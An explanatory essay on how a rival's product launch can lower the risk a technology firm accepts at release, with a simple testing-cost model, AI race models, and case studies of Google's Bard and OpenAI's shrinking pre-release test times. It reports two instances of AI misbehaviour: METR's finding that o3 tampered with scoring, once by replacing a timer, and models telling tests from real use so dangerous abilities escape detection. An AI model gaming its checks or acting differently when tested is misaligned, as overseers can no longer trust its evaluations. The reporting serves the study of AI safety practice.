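# How competitor launches change what technology firms will release

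## What a release threshold is and how a rival's launch can move it

A release threshold is the highest remaining risk a firm will accept when it releases a product. Remaining risk is the chance of serious harm that is left after pre-release testing and safeguards. No maker of phones, medicines or AI models reduces that chance to zero, so every launch implies a threshold, even if the firm has never written one down.

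A rival's launch can move the threshold. Once a competitor is selling, each extra week of testing may cost a firm more in lost sales, and the firm may ship at a level of risk that its staff would have refused a month earlier. If nobody has learned anything new about the product's safety since then, the change is a reset. People who warn of a "race to the bottom" in technology usually mean resets. But firms also hurry for reasons unrelated to rivals, and some slow down after a rival launches.

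### How firms decide to release

Most firms follow roughly the same steps before a release: engineers or clinicians test the product, reviewers judge the results, and someone senior approves it. A regulator makes the final decision on a new medicine and can block its release, but the firm itself decides for most software.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a safety framework, meaning a published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. Staff run automated tests on a new model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. If so, staff write a second report that describes the planned safeguards and assesses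 the remaining risk. The panel then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or asks for stronger protection.

The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release and accepts the remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the panel's members and can decide without them, so the panel can only advise. The board of directors can reverse a decision. An override is a release that senior staff order against their own reviewers' finding.

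This document requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no number. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, adds that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that it records why it finds the risk acceptable. What counts as acceptable still depends on judgment, so outsiders have to infer the actual threshold from the firm's decisions. For example, if a firm ships a product that its reviewers gave a 2% chance of a serious incident and holds back another at 4%, its actual threshold is somewhere between the two.

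Written rules also change, sometimes for good reason. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after its model Astra came close to a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. The change does not count as a reset because it responded to new evidence about OpenAI's own product.

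### A simple model of when to stop testing

Engineers have treated the question of when to stop testing software as a mathematical problem since about 1980. A stripped-down version needs four quantities:

- p0, the chance of a serious incident if the firm launches with no further testing;
- k, the rate at which testing removes that risk;
- L, what an incident would cost the firm;
- c, the cost of delay, which is what the firm loses for each week it holds the product back.

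After t weeks of testing, the chance of an incident is p0·e^(−kt). The firm's expected cost is the price of waiting plus the expected loss from an incident:

C(t) = c·t + L·p0·e^(−kt)

Testing a little longer adds cost at a rate of c per week and removes expected loss at a rate of k·L·p0·e^(−kt) per week. The firm should stop when the two are equal, which happens when remaining risk has fallen to

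p* = c/(kL)

and the time this takes is t* = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·L/c). If c is at least k·p0·L, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and the firm launches at once. The starting risk p0 does not appear in p*. A more dangerous product gets a longer test, and the firm stops at the same level of risk.

Suppose p0 is 4%, k is 0.2 a week and L is $500 million. If delay costs $1 million a week, the firm tests for about 6.9 weeks and accepts a 1% risk. If a rival's launch raises the cost of delay to $3 million a week, the firm tests for about 1.4 weeks and accepts a 3% risk, though the product is unchanged. At that higher cost of delay, the old schedule has an expected cost of $25.8 million, compared with $19.3 million for the shorter one. At $4 million a week, the firm would not test at all.

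The formula assumes that each week of testing removes the same share of the remaining risk, but in practice the last faults are often the hardest to find. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go undetected. Testers also learn as they go. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule that the statisticians Dalal and Mallows proposed in 1988, which bases the decision to stop on how many bugs have turned up so far. A firm following such a rule may properly stop ahead of schedule, so a short test is not necessarily reckless.

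### When other people bear part of the harm

L is the firm's own loss. Suppose an incident would do $2.5 billion of damage in total, of which the firm pays $500 million. If L were the full $2.5 billion and delay still cost $1 million a week, the threshold would be 0.2% and the firm would test for about 15 weeks instead of seven.

Not every firm with limited liability launches too soon, because customers also lose something while they wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a monopolist's timing matches society's when the ratio of outside harm to the firm's own liability equals the ratio of customers' benefit to the firm's profit. In the example above, outsiders bear four times as much of the harm as the firm does. If customers also lose $4 million for each week of delay, against the firm's $1 million, then society's cost of delay and its loss from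 an incident are both five times the firm's, so the firm's threshold and society's are both 1%.

After a rival launches, the firm's threshold no longer matches society's. The firm's cost of delay triples because buyers are going elsewhere, which raises its threshold to 3%. Society's threshold should stay the same or fall, because a sale that moves from one company to another is mostly not a loss to society, and customers who can already buy something similar lose less by waiting. By hurrying, the firm saves about $6.5 million and adds $40 million to everyone else's expected losses. Bengio and colleagues describe both pressures on AI developers, who risk losing market share if they delay a release for testing and have less reason to pay for safety when third parties bear the harm.

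### Three routes from a rival's launch to a lower bar

The most familiar way a rival's launch moves the threshold is by changing how much a firm loses by waiting. Choi and colleagues list reasons why being early helps in AI: users supply data that improve the product, better in-house models speed up work on the next one, and customers find it hard to switch once a system has learned their habits. But if most of the reward goes to whoever is first, a rival's launch leaves the firm with less to gain by rushing.

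A rival's product also gives the firm a new baseline. Its managers may start to judge their own product by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people can already buy, instead of its total danger. OpenAI lists the baseline risk from other companies' models among the things its reviewers weigh, and a separate clause allows weaker safeguards in some cases after a rival's release. In the model, a firm that believes half the harm would happen anyway counts only half of L, so its threshold doubles. This reasoning has some merit for misuse, since a criminal refused by one chatbot can go to another. It is much weaker for accidents, because a phone that catches fire adds to the damage other phones cause. If every firm uses the others as its baseline, the baseline can also drift.

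The last way a rival's launch can move the threshold is by changing what managers think the public and regulators will accept. If a rival releases a rough product and gets only a few bad headlines and no fine, managers at other firms may lower their estimate of L. They have learned something real about how such releases are punished, but nothing about whether they are safe, so a change in the threshold for this reason is still a reset.

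A rival's product failure can reverse these effects. Regulators pay closer attention, which raises L. A withdrawn product no longer takes customers, which lowers c. If the two products share parts or methods, the failure is also evidence about the firm's own product, so p0 goes up. Choi and colleagues find a related reason for caution in a model where each of two firms can launch now or run more tests and decide later. When the products are much alike and in-house testing is poor, each firm would like the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Both may then launch later than would be best for them jointly. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome shifts from premature launches to this mutual waiting, and then to neither firm launching early. For some values in between, it is stable for both firms to wait and also stable for both to launch. The economists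 call the case where both launch a race driven by fear of missing out, because either firm would wait if it expected the other to.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states competing over risky technologies, contains a similar result. When rivalry is moderate, or the side that is behind is not very capable, being behind is not enough to make cutting corners worthwhile, so that side does not use the risky technology until it has caught up.

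### "Racing to the precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a randomly assigned ability x, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams.

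When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams n or their enmity e rises. Safety rises with µ, because the more ability counts, the less a team gains by skimping on safety. Once µ reaches en, every team chooses complete safety.

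Knowledge changes the answer. If abilities are public, the leading team needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second, and it sets its safety at its lead divided by e. A narrow lead makes for a dangerous winner. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
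| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot, because a weak team, which takes more risks, is then less likely to win. Public knowledge of teams' abilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and ability matters little (a small µ).

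Later work supports the finding on the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

The finding on knowledge is less secure because it assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a weaker competitor sometimes wins. In this model, when knowledge is public, competitors who discover that they are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety, while those who discover that they are close cut it sharply. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in very decisive races, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Few product markets are like that, since the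 second phone or chatbot to arrive can still sell well.

In the 2013 model, each team also chooses only once, at the same time as the others, so nobody launches first or reacts to a rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would end both firms' profits. Both firms race when that risk is low, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up when it is high, and either can happen in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond. In this model, it therefore helps if firms can see each other's work, which is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result.

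*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people behave as the models assume. In the experiment, 338 people played a game in pairs, choosing each round between a safe step and a faster, better-paid unsafe one. Unsafe steps raised a player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the experimenters' prediction, players were no more careful under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe step as after a safe one, and players who fell behind also took more risks. However, the experimenters looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and the players were risking their own winnings in a short game, with no reviewers to overrule and no third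 parties to hurt. The result makes it plausible that firms react to rivals in a similar way, but doesn't show that they do.

### Telling a reset from ordinary haste

A short test after a rival's launch is weak evidence that a firm has reset its release threshold, as the release model shows. Each row below changes one thing in the example, starting from a cost of delay of $1 million a week.

| What changes | Risk accepted | Weeks of testing | Reset? |
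|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 6.9 | No |
| A rival's launch triples the cost of delay | 3% | 1.4 | Yes |
| After a rival's launch, the firm counts half the loss | 2% | 3.5 | Yes |
| The product proves half as risky as first thought | 1% | 3.5 | No |
| Testing removes risk twice as fast | 0.5% | 5.2 | No |
| A rival's failure doubles the expected loss | 0.5% | 10.4 | Yes, downward |
| A rival's failure doubles the estimate of p0 | 1% | 10.4 | No |

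Two of these firms test for 3.5 weeks, but only one has lowered its release threshold. A firm with better tools can cut its testing time by a quarter and still release a safer product. This may apply to AI, where OpenAI gave more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests.

Better evidence comes from inside the firm. The most direct would be two dated documents, one from before the rival's launch and one from after, showing that the firm accepted different levels of risk on the same test results. The written justifications that OpenAI promises would be good evidence if outsiders could read them. The next best evidence is a comparison of similar products that one firm released before and after the rival's launch. Including firms that faced no new rival in the same months strengthens the comparison, because it helps to remove industry-wide trends such as faster testing. An override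 shows that somebody released a product at a risk the reviewers would not accept. Linking it to a rival also requires signs that senior staff used to follow the reviewers' advice, or a record of them giving the competitor as their reason.

Firms also hurry for reasons other than a rival's launch, such as low cash reserves, an approaching trade fair or holiday season, or a contract deadline. Two companies may launch within weeks of each other because the same component or research result became available to both at the same time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for future rewards, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. The first two would push even a firm with no competitors to hurry.

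The public record also overrepresents rushed launches that went wrong. Suppose firms rush out 100 products with a 3% risk of a serious incident and hold another 100 until the risk falls to 1%. On average, three of the rushed products and one of the delayed ones will cause a serious incident. Courts, regulators and reporters will investigate those four, and anyone who reads their files will find that three of the four were rushed. The internal emails about the 97 rushed launches that did no harm stay private, as do most emails about delays. A firm that holds a product back and quietly fixes a fault has no recall to explain, and usually leaves no public sign that anyone had pressed it to hurry.

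## Google's Bard after ChatGPT

Google opened its chatbot Bard to limited public access on 21 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The effect of ChatGPT's launch on Google's release decisions is unusually well documented. The New York Times saw an internal presentation about new review rules, employees told reporters about the argument over Bard, and the manager they accused of overriding her own reviewers responded on the record.

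### The chatbot Google held back

Google had a capable chatbot, Meena, years earlier. An engineer, Daniel De Freitas, led the work, and Google described the system in a 2020 research paper. OpenAI had at first given a version of GPT-2, an early text generator, to researchers but not the public, and the Meena team wanted to do something similar. Google's leaders refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project. His account comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

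The team renamed the system LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) and kept improving it. Executives let the Google Assistant team experiment with it but would not allow a public demonstration. De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer left in late 2021 to start their own chatbot company. In August 2022 Google gave consumers a limited version of LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, an app for testing prototypes. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, told The Washington Post that the company had planned a full release for the end of that year. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the Post's article as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

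At a Google staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google and that it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". CNBC reported the exchange, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes it. Some of Google's caution also came from worries about safety. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google at the time and now runs Microsoft's AI division, recalled on a podcast covered by ITPro that many colleagues had raised such concerns about LaMDA.

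Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and it could make Google liable if the answer is harmful or plagiarized. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in 2020, told the Post that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. In the release model, that describes a firm that would lose a lot from an incident and little from delay. Gebru expected ChatGPT to change how much Google would lose by waiting, because its managers "might think it's a threat to their core business".

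### "Code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than two weeks later, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met to discuss the company's AI plans. Pichai declared a "code red" that upended existing plans, and Google prepared to show more than 20 new products during 2023. These details come from a slide presentation that The New York Times reviewed for a January 2023 article.

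The presentation described a fast track called the "Green Lane" that would push the employees who check for fairness and ethics to approve products sooner. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews. Google would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing the technology.

The third change, recalibrating the acceptable level of risk, changes the release standard itself. A faster review can apply the same standard, and a team that reviews its own work might still apply it honestly, despite an obvious interest in the result. "Recalibrate" could mean accepting more risk or less, but the plan was meant to speed up releases, so a stricter standard would make little sense. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, commented that the word obviously meant "increase". He was a competitor with a reason to criticize Google, but his reading is the natural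 one. The Times reported no figure for the old or new level.

According to the same article, Google set a "lower bar" for some products, where it would try to curb toxic, dangerous or false output instead of preventing it. The bar was lower than the one for the planned chatbot version of search, for which accuracy and safety were priorities. A company can reasonably hold its search engine to a higher standard than a tool for making wallpaper, so different standards for different products in the same month do not show that Google had lowered any of them.

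After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the review council that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff. In a recording the Times reviewed, she paraphrased Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She added that some executives had said they would maintain safety standards. The Times article, published in April 2023, is available from Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

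In December, Gennai told her group, which was responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored products for readiness in several categories. She said engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Bloomberg reported the remark in an April 2023 investigation, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

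Gennai's figures are the only public numbers that resemble a release threshold before and after a change, but she was suggesting what might be enough, not announcing a rule. A fairness score of 85% also does not mean a 15% chance of harm. The later dispute over Bard was mainly about false and dangerous answers, for which nobody has reported a score.

### A rushed announcement

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before a Microsoft event about adding OpenAI's technology to the Bing search engine. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that Bard ran on LaMDA and would go first to "trusted testers", then to the public "in the coming weeks". Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in an early public demonstration.

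Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value (Search Engine Land, *Alternative facts?*), and its share price fell by almost 9% (Elias, 2023, *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*). Employees called the Bard presentation "rushed" and "botched".

Investors may have been reacting to the mistake, to the possibility that Microsoft would take Google's search users, or to both. If the mistake caused the $100 billion loss, Google had reason to test for longer, but if the loss came from looking slow, it had reason to hurry. In the release model the threshold is c/(kL), so it doesn't change if the cost of delay c and the loss from an incident L rise by the same proportion. Google released Bard six weeks after announcing it, as originally planned.

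Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, later denied that the company had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Testifying in the US government's antitrust case, she pointed out that Microsoft's presentation had also contained errors. Search Engine Land called her account a rewriting of history, because Microsoft had sent out invitations on 2 February and Google's news came less than a day before the event. The timing is good evidence that Google hurried the announcement, but it reveals little about risk, because hardly anyone outside Google could use Bard yet. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, told employees on 2 March that Bard had not launched, after they asked what had gone wrong with the launch.

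### The reviewers' objection

Google asked employees to test Bard before its release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it often gave instructions for landing a plane that would have caused a crash, and a third said its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" to an internal group, where nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. Bloomberg reported these accounts, citing internal documents and 18 current and former workers.

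Complaints like these are weaker evidence than a formal review. Thousands of people testing a chatbot will find terrible answers in any version of it, and the published excerpts do not show how often such answers occurred. Some people at Google believed the company had done enough safety checks and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The comparison with competitors is an argument about marginal risk, the risk Bard would add to that of chatbots already in use, and it became possible once ChatGPT was released.

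In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's imminent release because they believed it was not ready despite its safeguards. Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks, according to people who spoke to the Times. Bloomberg's sources also said that she had overruled the evaluation.

Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not solely hers. By her account, she sent the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who together approved a limited experimental launch with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

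Both sides agree that the reviewers wrote an evaluation, that Gennai changed it, and that Google then released Bard. They disagree about whether her changes made the risks look smaller. Comparing the original and edited texts would settle this, but neither news organization quoted from them. The two investigations may share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be.

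On either account, someone appears to have overridden the reviewers, though it is less certain who. If the senior leaders knew that the reviewers wanted to stop the release, the leaders overrode them. If Gennai removed that recommendation before the leaders saw it, she overrode the reviewers, and the leaders approved Bard without important advice. Sharing the decision among several executives spreads responsibility but does not answer the reviewers' objection.

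### How much protection the word "experiment" gave

Google limited Bard's launch by requiring people to sign up for access (Liedtke, 2023, *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot*). *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test* (Liedtke, 2023) reports that Google also added warnings, and that Bard made mistakes but was open about its flaws when an Associated Press reporter spent several hours with it.

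A waitlist protects users by limiting how many people a fault can reach before the company fixes it. If one conversation in 100,000 led to a serious injury, a trial of 100,000 conversations would cause one injury on average, while 100 million conversations would cause a thousand. But a waitlist doesn't reduce the risk in each conversation, so a person who follows bad advice about diving is in as much danger in a small trial as in a large one. A disclaimer helps only if the person takes it seriously.

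Google said it had made Bard a limited experiment because of the internal debates. The waitlist may well have been a concession to critics, since the company had spoken in February of releasing Bard widely. But the "experiment" label predated the waitlist, as Krawczyk and Pichai were already using it at the staff meeting on 2 March. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided, after the code red, that the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products if the company called them "experiments". A label chosen for that reason can limit the damage to Google's reputation, but it does not protect users from those shortcomings.

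Calling Bard an experiment also weakened the review. Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. Staged access normally lets a company learn from a small group of users before it decides whether to admit more, and it works better if independent reviewers help decide at each stage. Google's limit on the number of users was a safeguard, but the label also let the company bypass its reviewers on the decision to launch.

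### Was Bard a reset?

A reset requires a company to accept more risk after a rival's launch, with no new evidence about safety to explain the change. Google's presentation from the weeks after ChatGPT's release is strong evidence for the first part, because it records a plan to change how much risk the company would take. Google's public explanation is also consistent with a reset, because it cites excitement about chatbots, which is a reason to hurry but not evidence that Bard was safe. The company told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products and that, because of the excitement at the time, it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it was not perfect.

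The best alternative explanation is that the product had improved. Google said it had raised LaMDA's scores for safety and accuracy over the years, and Bard in 2023 was a different system from the one Google's leaders had turned down in 2020. If it had improved enough, Bard could have met the old standard. The March evaluation counts against this, since the people who had examined Bard most recently thought it was not ready. Gennai's remarks in December about accepting lower scores also count against it. No published account gives test results from both periods on the same measures, so the two systems cannot be compared directly.

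Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 even without pressure from OpenAI. Lemoine claimed that Google had planned a release for late 2022, and the company had been demonstrating AI search products internally since early that year. This weakens the case that ChatGPT caused Google to release a chatbot at all. It does less to weaken the claim that ChatGPT changed the terms of release, because the code red, Walker's message and the new review rules all came after ChatGPT's launch.

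Overriding reviewers is better evidence of a reset if senior staff used to follow their advice. Google's record on this is mixed. Its leaders had repeatedly refused to release Meena and LaMDA, but two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were voluntary in 2023, and Gebru said that the people warning of harm had never had real power. The reviewers may have seemed influential before ChatGPT mainly because they advised a delay that Google already wanted.

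The documents prove that Google planned to change its tolerance for risk in response to ChatGPT. Google very likely released Bard at a level of risk it would have refused in October 2022, but this is an inference. How far the threshold moved is unknown. The investigations were published within weeks of the launch and reported no injuries from Bard, so they provide evidence about Google's decision but little about how much harm followed.

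### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Two years later, another label, "preview", affected what Google told outsiders about a model's safety. In late March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, under that label without publishing a model card. Model cards, Google's name for system cards, describe how a company tested a model and what it found. At a White House meeting in 2023, Google had promised to publish such reports for major releases that went beyond the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

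Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after releasing the model. The card said a detailed technical report would follow only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back results until full release. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

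A longer report came out in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5, which it had declined to comment on in April. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Under that definition, calling a model a preview would not delay the report.

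The delay is much weaker evidence of a reset than the Bard dispute. A company can test a model thoroughly and publish the results late, and Google said it had completed its tests before release. No internal document connects the delay to a particular competitor. OpenAI had also published a system card weeks late that year, and critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 thin, so the cause may have been a loosening of standards across the industry. The delay did prevent outsiders from checking the tests during the first weeks of public use.

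Google has published cards frequently since then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 for the Gemini family dated between February and early November 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February and Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. The list can't be used to tell how promptly each card appeared, because some of its dates are for later updates. Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, more than two months after its first card came out. Measuring the delays would require each card's original publication date and the date the public first got access to the model.

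For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind published a separate report under its safety framework, explaining how it thinks about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Cards for smaller updates are shorter, and the *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card refers readers to the previous model's card for more on known limitations. This avoids repetition when models arrive every few weeks, but readers have to work out which of the older findings still apply.

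Google has also changed who approves a release. Launch Review, a forum inside Google DeepMind, now approves new models, according to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026). This places approval within the division that builds the models. A Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors also reviews launches and makes recommendations.

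## How long OpenAI tested its models, from GPT-4 to o3

ChatGPT pushed Google to hurry, and OpenAI's staff soon complained about rushed launches too. Most of the evidence about OpenAI concerns how many days or months testers had with each model before its public release.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week, in an article that the Sun Journal also ran. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for work that had once taken months. Goldbach (2025) transcribed her article in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

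Outside testers have published their own figures on testing time, most regularly METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI models could cause a catastrophe. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen, collects such figures from documents by testers and AI companies. An AI model compiled the list and its publisher only spot-checked it, though most entries quote the original document.

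| Model and release | Rival event | Reported testing time | Who reported it | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | None named | Six months | Financial Times | It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | None named | One week for catastrophic risks; about ten weeks for outside experts | Washington Post; miclchen | The week was enough, but "squeezed" |
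| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | None named | One week for METR | METR | It found no significant rise in risk over existing models |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | Pressure from Google, Meta and xAI; Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late March | Under a week for some testers; three weeks for METR | Financial Times; miclchen | Automated tests had shortened the work |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | None named | Three weeks for METR | miclchen | It arranged outside tests of several major risks |

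GPT-4's testers had six months for their evaluations as a whole, while the one week for GPT-4o covers only one set of tests that OpenAI ran just before launch. Outside experts had been trying to provoke harmful behavior from earlier versions of GPT-4o since the beginning of March, so the closest comparison is between six months and ten weeks, which is still a large cut.

METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, a week with GPT-4.5, and about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, so its time with OpenAI's models did not shrink steadily. In the month when the Financial Times reported drastic cuts, METR had more time than it had been given for o1-preview or GPT-4.5. Other testers may have had less time, and three weeks is still far short of six months.

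### GPT-4o and the launch party

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its safety framework. Company leaders had set a May launch date, and some members of the safety team told the Post that they felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before those tests had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three anonymous sources said.

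A member of the team that ran the tests said he had warned company leaders in April that time would be tight, and that they had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The party could therefore have gone ahead even if the tests had gone badly, so the invitation does not prove that OpenAI would have released a dangerous model.

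The fallback could protect the public only if the tests found the problem in time. The team had also warned OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyze the results. A panel that gets results days before a fixed launch date can still object but has less chance to ask for another experiment.

The team partly made up for the short week by holding dry runs beforehand and arranging for human evaluators to stand by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team member said the tests were complete, but that the company was rethinking its approach and colleagues had agreed, "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners, noted that it had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work, and promised more time in future.

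The episode shows a compressed schedule but little evidence of a reset. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and none told the Post that leaders had ignored a bad result, so this was not an override like the one alleged at Google. OpenAI was using the framework on a major model for the first time, so there was no earlier run to compare it with. The Post's sources blamed a date set by management and did not name a competitor's launch.

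OpenAI also seems to have rushed safety work before that spring. William Saunders, a research engineer who left the company in February 2024, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both descriptions fit a company that had a lot to lose by delaying releases, but they don't show that a particular rival had increased the potential loss.

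### o3 and the tests that OpenAI left out

The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week, and that people familiar with the matter attributed the shorter tests to "competitive pressures" from Google, Meta, xAI and others. Someone who was testing o3, a model built for multi-step reasoning, said OpenAI wanted to release it faster "because there is more demand for it" and called the hurry reckless.

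METR described a less extreme schedule, though it was not satisfied with it. Its researchers wrote that they had tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini "over only three weeks". OpenAI said 15 days in the two models' system card, which is the same length if OpenAI was counting working days. The company also gave early versions to the American and British government AI institutes and to two private testing groups.

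In those weeks, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at METR's tasks. In one task, o3 had to make a piece of software run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts it tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timer so that the software appeared to finish almost instantly. METR did not think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* quotes METR as saying that testing a model's abilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

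The more serious complaint in the Financial Times was that OpenAI had skipped some tests. A criminal might fine-tune a model, or train it further, on virology data, for example. OpenAI had committed to building fine-tuned versions itself to see how dangerous they could become. But it had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model, and had not reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, warned that AI developers might therefore be underestimating their models' worst risks. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed way to run such tests and that its methods were the best available.

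The day before it released o3, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the one with the clause about competitors' releases (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Adler objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. This is better evidence of a lowered standard than the number of days spent testing, because faster computers might make up for fewer days but not for tests that nobody runs. But OpenAI might have dropped the requirement because the tests were expensive or had taught it little, and the timing alone does not show that a rival was the reason.

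### Does less time mean less safety?

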